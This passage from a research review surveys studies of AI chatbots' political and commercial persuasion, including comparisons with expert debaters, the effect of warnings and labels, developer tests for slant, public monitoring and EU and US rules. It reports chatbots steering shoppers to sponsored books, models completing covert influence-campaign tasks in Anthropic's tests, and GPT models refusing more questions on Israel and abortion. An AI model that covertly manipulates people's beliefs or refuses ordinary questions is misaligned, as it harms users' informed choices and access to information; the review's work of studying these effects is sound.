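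In the first, in August 2025, participants talked to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4, while others watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds in which a human advocate made the case. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots shifted opinion by 13.6 percentage points. The video for that issue failed to play, so Chen and colleagues used a result from an earlier study, which came to 5.9 after they adjusted it for differences between the samples. (These are percentage points, not points on a rating scale.)

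The earlier study used Claude 3.5 and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. The change in results since then is the main evidence that capability matters, but the experiments didn't vary capability separately. The models came from different companies, with different post-training and release dates, and any of these could explain why one persuaded better than another. A conversation of seven exchanges also lasts longer than a one-minute video and lets people raise objections, so its advantage may not come from better arguments.

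Grok 4 was in both experiments, so it allows a rough comparison between generations. In the second experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Grok 4 had averaged nearly 16 in August, so something other than the model had changed. One difference is that the chatbots in November always argued against the participant's existing view. Anthropic's lead over Grok 4 grew from about 3 percentage points to 7 between the two experiments, and OpenAI's from roughly zero to 4. These changes are consistent with newer models being more persuasive, but chance alone could produce changes about this large, and the comparison can't separate the effect of better reasoning from that of different post-training.

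The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the first held post-training constant and varied model size, while Chen and colleagues compared finished products. Developers use post-training to make models more capable, so a new model may be both more capable and more persuasive without being larger.

The studies disagree about whether telling a model to provide information makes it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of instruction and found no overall benefit. With the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 20.3 percentage points, up from 17.4 without it, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 to 11.0. In their analysis of 4,790 conversations, urging people to act was associated with larger shifts in opinion, while citing sources and numbers was not. This is only a correlation, and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest signing a petition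 once the person has begun to agree.

### AI against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gives a much closer comparison, because humans and AI models used the same chat window. Its four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The first three experiments used ten British policy questions and models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

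The researchers tried hard to make the human competition strong. They held a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours each on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

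| Human persuaders | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The shifts are in points out of 100, relative to a control group that chatted about something non-political. (The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a separate analysis of their own experiment, so it isn't exactly comparable with the other leads.)

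For the coaching, 43 debaters returned for eight hours of practice with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions and see how much each of their own conversations had persuaded the other person, as well as what the AI would have said at any point. They improved by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance (−0.5 to 2.5). The best individual human in the first two experiments had an estimated effect 4 points below the AI's average.

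When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the speed and length of the coached debaters' replies, it lost its lead over them. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The limits reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its difference from the coached debaters was then 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). So the AI could say far more than a very good human, but it didn't argue better per word.

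Whether this counts as superhuman persuasion depends on what "the same conditions" means. A campaign that can hold a million fast, detailed conversations has an advantage no human team could match. But in a three-line search summary, the AI has the same space as a human writer, so it loses its main known advantage. It is therefore still reasonable to assume that an AI summary has no more effect than one by an able human writer, though this assumption no longer describes persuasive chatbots well.

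Some of the experiment's rules also favoured the AI. Humans couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while waiting for a reply, as a real campaigner could. Everyone was talking to a stranger, so the results are weak evidence of how persuasive a friend or a family doctor would be.

Whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (.05) with how often the partner's claims were inaccurate. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. This suggests that a more capable model could persuade people by giving them better information, but that many of them wouldn't notice if it gave them worse information instead.

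### Petitions, donations and purchases

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by 21p. The stakes were small, and the canvassers presumably did not usually canvass by typing.

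AI can also persuade people to sign petitions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested this with eight real British petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive messages from the organisation. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, conversations with AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

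The versions of the AI that changed opinions most didn't produce the most petition signatures. The correlation between the two effects was .05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and .18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few conditions, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. But the second experiment also suggests that the two effects have different causes. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing their opinion but the worst for getting a signature. It still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of strategies. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had.

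Studies of gradual influence therefore need to measure belief and behaviour separately. A chatbot could affect politics by getting supporters of the insurance law to sign a petition, without changing anyone's view of the law. A drift in opinion measured on a 100-point scale might also have little effect on what people do.

A model's influence on shoppers can depend greatly on how a company uses it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book, and 20% would have picked a sponsored one if they had chosen at random. Between 22.4% and 61.1% did so, depending on the experimental condition. The study used five models and analysed the conditions separately from the models, so differences in capability alone don't explain the large range.

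### What this implies for ordinary summaries

All the persuasive models above had instructions to change people's minds, as did the chatbots in the election experiments published in Nature. A model writing a summary usually has no such instruction. The table compares the effect of one ordinary summary with those of deliberate persuasion.

| Contact | Compared with | Shift on a 100-point scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
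| Default history summary by GPT-4o | Wikipedia | 2.5 |
| Persuasive message of 200 words by GPT-4o | No persuasive text | 6.1 |
| Persuasive message of 200 words by GPT-4.5 | No persuasive text | 6.9 |
| Persuasive conversation, average of many conditions | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 |
| Persuasive conversation, AI against expert humans | Non-political conversation | About 13 |

The first row comes from Shu and colleagues' American readers, and the others come from British adults who rated particular policies. The first row also compares two texts, whereas the control groups in the other rows read or heard no argument. The safest reading is that one ordinary summary has a much smaller effect than one conversation meant to persuade, perhaps a quarter as large. But people will usually see far more summaries than persuasive conversations, so summaries could still have more influence in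 total.

Of the deliberate attempts at persuasion, the messages in the second and third rows are the most like a summary, because the reader can't reply. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that a conversation was more persuasive than a written message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. An earlier experiment with 24 models, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2024), found that increasing a model's size made single messages more persuasive by smaller and smaller amounts. If summaries follow the same pattern, they will become more influential only slowly as models improve.

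But a persuasive message is still an attempt to persuade. For an ordinary summary, the per-contact effect $d$ depends on two things:

$$d=b\times k$$

where $b$ is how far the text leans and $k$ is how far readers move for a given lean. Capability could push these in opposite directions. A better model may write more clearly and choose more relevant facts, which would raise $k$. It may also be better at noticing that it has left out one side, which would lower $b$. If $k$ rose by 20% and $b$ fell by half, the effect would be 40% smaller than before.

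The audits of political slant provide no evidence that $b$ depends mainly on capability. In the Washington Post's comparison, the most slanted and the most balanced answers both came from recent models by leading companies. Post-training and instructions are more likely explanations for the difference, and a company can change both without building a more capable model.

Framing may also depend less on capability than argument does. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people decide whether to change US defence spending while talking to a chatbot. Two versions of the chatbot framed the subject around particular values, and a third was neutral. The researchers controlled the content, yet people who talked to the value-framed versions made significantly different budget choices. Framing therefore doesn't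 seem to need many extra facts to influence people, though the study covered only one policy and the framing was deliberate.

Testing whether an unrequested slant has more effect in better models would be fairly simple. Researchers could take several sizes of one open model, give them all the same post-training and ask each for neutral summaries of the same 50 events. They would limit the length of the summaries and include some by skilled human writers. They would then measure the slant of every summary and how much each set changed its readers' opinions. On the same assumptions as for the six-month trial, detecting a 1-point difference between two models would require about 12,300 readers for each, or about 4,400 after adjusting for their initial opinions. That is a large sample, but *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had nearly 77,000 participants.

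Greater capability could also increase influence by making people use AI more. Suppose a better model has 15% more effect per contact, which is roughly what ten times the compute added in conversations meant to persuade. Any long-run total would also rise by 15%. But if the model is useful enough that people consult it on a subject daily instead of weekly, and a tenth of each shift remains after 30 days, the extra use alone makes the total nearly six times as large under the simple accumulation formula. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also cites evidence that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness does. A company could therefore gain a good deal of influence by improving its assistant at tasks unrelated to persuasion, such as spreadsheet work, if people then consult it more often.

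## Whether the influence can be noticed and corrected

A short warning can weaken the effect of a chatbot that argues openly for a position, but warnings haven't worked for writing suggestions. Labels on AI text seem to have little effect. AI companies test their models for political slant, though their published tests largely leave out editing and summarising. Outside researchers can't look up what a chatbot told people last month. European law bans manipulation only under conditions that a small, unplanned slant would probably not meet.

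### A warning before the conversation

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a few-sentence warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then had at least three exchanges with a model instructed to change their opinion.

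In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some of them also learned in advance which side it would argue. The control groups had the same kind of conversation without a warning.

| Study | Warning | Reduction in the shift, in points out of 100 | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
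| Housing | General | 1.8 | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| 15 questions | General | 3.2 | 0.0 to 6.5 |
| 15 questions | General, plus the side the model would argue | 3.5 | 0.1 to 6.9 |

Pooling the results, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut persuasion by 48% (37% to 60%). Knowing which side the model favored made no detectable difference. That is useful because nobody can tell users which way an undiscovered slant leans. People's trust in AI in general fell by only 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

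The estimate of one half is less certain than its interval suggests. Averaged in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1, while people without a warning moved by an average of 8.4. By that calculation, which weights the studies differently, the warning removed only about a quarter of the shift. Both calculations may understate the share of real persuasion that the warning removed. The model argued against anyone who had a clear opinion, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time anyway. The warning couldn't have prevented that part of the 8.4 points. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

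Participants read the warning once, just before talking to a model that was trying to persuade them. Someone who sees the same notice above every chat will presumably stop reading it. A warning might also make people resist a chatbot that is right, such as one correcting a conspiracy theory. Orchinik and Rand say researchers still need to test this.

Longer training can help too. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training, and afterwards AI was less likely to persuade them in several realistic scenarios. The exercise seems to work, but it isn't clear why. Although participants' scores on an AI literacy questionnaire rose, higher scores didn't predict better resistance, and their trust in AI hardly changed.

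### Why a warning may not help a writer

In Williams-Ceci's study, warning people about a biased writing assistant didn't reduce its effect on their opinions. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews the theory behind warnings, which holds that people reinterpret a message once they recognise it as an attempt to influence them, and that advance notice prompts them to think of counterarguments. The warnings may have failed because people using a writing assistant have nobody to argue with, whereas a chatbot that argues for denser housing makes claims they can dispute.

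An autocomplete suggestion only offers a way to finish what the writer has begun, and many of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed just checked whether they agreed with it. A writer who has been warned about the influence might check each suggestion more carefully and still leave out something she would have written on her own. For example, if she is writing about an insurance law, she might never get to the story of her cousin's broken wrist.

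This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in topic, wording and size. The writing experiment was probably too small to detect a reduction of a quarter. If that is the true benefit of a warning in conversation, the two results may not conflict. Researchers could test the explanation by giving the same warning to people who chat with a biased model and people who write with it, on the same topic.

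A reader of a summary is somewhere between the two. Once warned, she can discount loaded wording, but she can't fill in the 300 hospital cases if she has never heard of them. A warning helps with omissions only if it leads her to check a second source.

### Labels on AI text

Readers can learn from a label that AI wrote something, but not why it might be slanted. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and others saw no label. The messages shifted opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the labels made no significant difference to the size of the shift. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*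 similarly found that telling Spanish speakers that some statements about gender came from AI didn't change how much they agreed with those statements.

However, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes research in which readers trusted news articles less when the articles were labeled as AI-generated, even though they rated them as accurate and fair. A label could therefore reduce readers' trust in an honest newspaper without changing the effect of a slanted message.

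The shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* challenges Orchinik and Rand more directly, because it combined labels with a warning about motive. In one condition, researchers told participants that the chatbot would promote some products and marked those products "Sponsored". The researchers concluded that such disclosure appears insufficient. When they later explained the manipulation in full, the sales rate in this group fell by 5 percentage points, about as much as among people who had seen no disclosure, so participants had apparently learned little from the labels. Someone looking for a book may also see less reason to resist a recommendation than someone defending a political opinion.

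### How developers test for slant

If developers find a slant in a model, they can correct it for every user at once. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test in which a model receives two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. A second model grades whether the two answers are equally detailed, helpful and well supported. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics.

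| Model | Even-handed pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that the company evaluates each model this way before launch, and that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%.

The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may have favoured Anthropic's models. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs, whereas human graders in a similar task agreed on only 85%. This is good evidence that the grading is consistent, but models that share a slant could also agree that a slanted answer is fair. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite but didn't do what the user had asked.

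OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A GPT-5 model graded the answers for five faults. One of these, asymmetric coverage, means stressing one perspective or leaving others out, which is close to emphasis framing. The GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than earlier models, and emotionally charged liberal questions produced the least objective answers.

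OpenAI also applied the grading to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias. That share is small partly because most answers aren't about politics. If one answer in 100 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. The test also excludes answers that depend on web search, so it can't detect a slant that comes from partisan websites.

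Neither test covers the cases that matter most for gradual influence. A model could get full marks from Anthropic's grader for writing equally good essays for and against the insurance law, but still open with the cost to small firms whenever someone asks a neutral question about what parliament did. The seven kinds of task Anthropic names in its test don't include editing or summarising. A grader that sees only an edited post can't tell that the original was less enthusiastic.

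The method that Tsirtsis and colleagues used on Twitter posts would fill part of this gap. A developer could run equal numbers of posts for and against a law through its editing feature and compare their positions before and after. To test summaries, it could have a model condense a long, balanced report many times and count how many facts from each side remain.

Short tests can also miss what happens in a long conversation. The company Vetto had a simulated user try to draw models away from neutrality over 26 to 30 messages. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%, although it had been the most balanced model in the Washington Post's comparison. This is a company's own benchmark with only 54 scenarios, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but a model can evidently do well on one test of neutrality and badly on another.

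A good score also applies only to the product the company tested. Anthropic notes that businesses building products on Claude don't have to follow its standards of even-handedness, as long as they obey its usage policy. A trade association could therefore take a model that scored well, instruct it to stress the costs of regulation, and offer it to members as an assistant.

### Whether safety frameworks would register small effects

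AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which describe which capabilities would require extra protections before a release. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The April 2025 version removed persuasion from the tracked categories and left it mainly to the company's usage policies and rules for model behaviour. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Its threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, likely causing severe harm.

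Anthropic's election tests also look for misuse. Before launching Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, Anthropic tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run a covert political influence campaign by themselves. Without safeguards, those two models completed more than half of the tasks, though they would still have needed substantial human direction. With safeguards, the latest models refused nearly all of the tasks. For Opus 5, a later model, Anthropic introduced longer test conversations about election integrity.

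These are sensible tests for a propaganda machine, but they would not flag the history summary that moved readers by 2.5 points, even if a hundred million people read it every week. Their thresholds cover what a model can do to one person, or what a malicious user can do with it, but not how many people use the model each day or whether its answers all lean the same way. A company could instead limit the average lean of its ordinary answers and tighten the limit as its audience grows, but this would require a measure of lean that people on both sides accept.

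### Answers that leave no public record

Nobody can go back and read the answers that chatbots gave last year, whereas the newspapers that McCombs and Shaw analysed in 1968 are still available. Metaxa and Engler (2026) explain why in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The same model can give different answers to the same question asked twice in a row, and companies can change a model or its instructions without telling anyone. Google's AI summary disappears when the user closes the page. The safety filters and other software around a model also affect its output, and memory features now adapt answers to each user's job, location and past conversations.

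Suppose half of a city's voters asked a chatbot about an insurance law in the week before a referendum on it, and the company updated the model the day after the vote. Researchers who later suspected a slant could test only the new version. The company might have kept records of the conversations, but drawing on two decades of experience with social media, Metaxa and Engler argue that researchers can't rely on companies to share data.

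One proposal is for independent researchers to ask the major models the same questions every day or week and keep all the answers. AI Watchman, a system built by the researchers who proposed this, already does so weekly for hundreds of topics. Its records indicate that GPT-4.1 may have begun refusing more questions related to Israel in August 2025. A month later, while Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion, then returned to normal within a week. The timing doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI made a decision about either subject, but without the weekly record, nobody outside the company could have known to ask.

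The main obstacle is the number of answers a monitor has to collect. Metaxa and Engler found that they need to repeat each question 15 to 25 times for a reliable result. With 300 topics, seven chatbots and 20 repetitions, that makes 42,000 answers a week in a single language. Even then, some topics will look slanted by chance. If a chatbot is equally likely to lean either way in each answer, at least 15 of its 20 answers on a topic will lean the same way about 4% of the time. A monitor using that threshold would wrongly flag about 12 of the 300 topics for each chatbot. Repeating the test on those 12 would clear nearly all of them.

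Refusals are also much easier to count than choices of emphasis. A monitor that uses fresh accounts won't see the answers a chatbot gives to someone whose history it has stored. Volunteers could provide those answers through a browser extension like the one Agarwal and Sen used, though they would give up some privacy. Metaxa and Engler also want legal protection for this kind of research, because some social media companies have taken legal action against researchers, and AI companies may do the same.

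### Tracing a slant to its cause

Repeating a question can show that a slant isn't an accident, but it can't show whether training or instructions caused it. To make the cause traceable, Camargo proposes that companies keep signed, tamper-evident records of which model, hidden instructions and settings they use at any time. Authorised auditors could then check whether anything had changed between a test and the public release, without the company having to publish its trade secrets. The records would prove that the declared settings were in use, but people would still have to judge whether those settings were fair.

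A slanted summary affects its readers in the same way whatever caused the slant. The cause matters more to a regulator, because a company concealing an instruction to favour one side is quite different from a company using training data that happened to lean that way.

### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, covers an AI system only if it meets all of these conditions:

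1. It uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. This leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them, to another person or to a group.

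A summary that presents the insurance law as a burden would probably fail the first condition if the slant came from training, since nobody used a technique on purpose and the reader can see every word. A summary slanted by a hidden instruction to stress the costs would be more likely to meet it. The later conditions would still be hard to meet. If 5,000 voters switched sides in the referendum, nobody could identify them, and a court would hesitate to call the result of a lawful vote a significant harm. Camargo points out that the effect on each person may be close to zero while the sum across millions is large, and finds it hard to fit such influence into a law written for more visible manipulation. The Act's preamble does mention harm that accumulates over time, but in a passage about exploiting people's vulnerabilities.

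Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the rest of the Act leaves the gap open:

- Developers of general-purpose models must document how they test them, but it is unclear whether they have to test for slanted editing.
- Developers of the largest models must also assess "systemic risks", which Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt would include biased edits.
- Systems intended to influence votes count as high-risk, but a button that improves posts has no such intention.
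- Publishers must disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The labelling experiments suggest that wider disclosure to readers would do little to reduce persuasion in any case.

The Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to elections and civic debate, among other things. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would count a biased editing tool among these risks without proof that its edits change opinions or votes, though the wording seems broad enough to include one. They add that biased text, unlike disinformation, needn't be false or misleading.

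Pessimism about systemic risks may be excessive. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as a risk that signatories must assess. Metaxa and Engler think this could cover manipulation of a model's political answers. But the code describes a strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, which fits a planned campaign better than an accidental slant, and signing it is voluntary.

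Courts may want evidence that slanted edits change what people think, and researchers can't easily get it without data from the platforms. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to such data. But according to a report that Tsirtsis and colleagues cite, all the platforms have withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to help fund an independent body that would arrange access.

### Who decides what is neutral

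If lawmakers closed the gap by requiring AI systems to be neutral, somebody would have to define neutrality, and a government that defined it could choose the slant. In July 2025, US President Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a set of policies supported mostly by the left, and it gives no conservative example.

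There is a reasonable case for such a rule. Audits find that most major chatbots lean left, and taxpayers of every party pay for the ones that agencies use. The order doesn't apply to private customers, and it lets companies meet part of the requirement by disclosing their instructions and test results. It also forbids only partisan judgements that developers intentionally build in, so it wouldn't cover latent bias.

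The worry is that Trump's order will also affect models used outside government, because a company would rather train one model than two. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's publication of its even-handedness results to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The order can't be the only reason for those tests, since Anthropic says it has reported on political bias for every model since February 2025, five months before Trump signed the order. Still, a company that hopes for federal contracts has a reason to worry more about a slant the government dislikes than about the opposite slant.

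Metaxa and Engler call the order misguided and harmful, and they question neutrality as a goal. They cite research in which training models to be truthful also made them lean left, so removing the lean might make the answers less accurate. They also report that Alexandra Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, predicts that some laws will stop models from giving information about reproductive rights. In China, models such as DeepSeek already refuse about a third of questions on politically sensitive topics. Users can tell from a refusal that something is missing, but a framing required by the state would look to them like any other answer.

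Transparency rules avoid some of this danger, because a government doesn't have to decide which answers are fair to require companies to publish their hidden instructions and log every change. But publication doesn't correct anything unless someone studies what the instructions do. The guideline behind Grok's slant on abortion was already public, but a research team still needed more than a thousand of Grok's claims to work out its effect.
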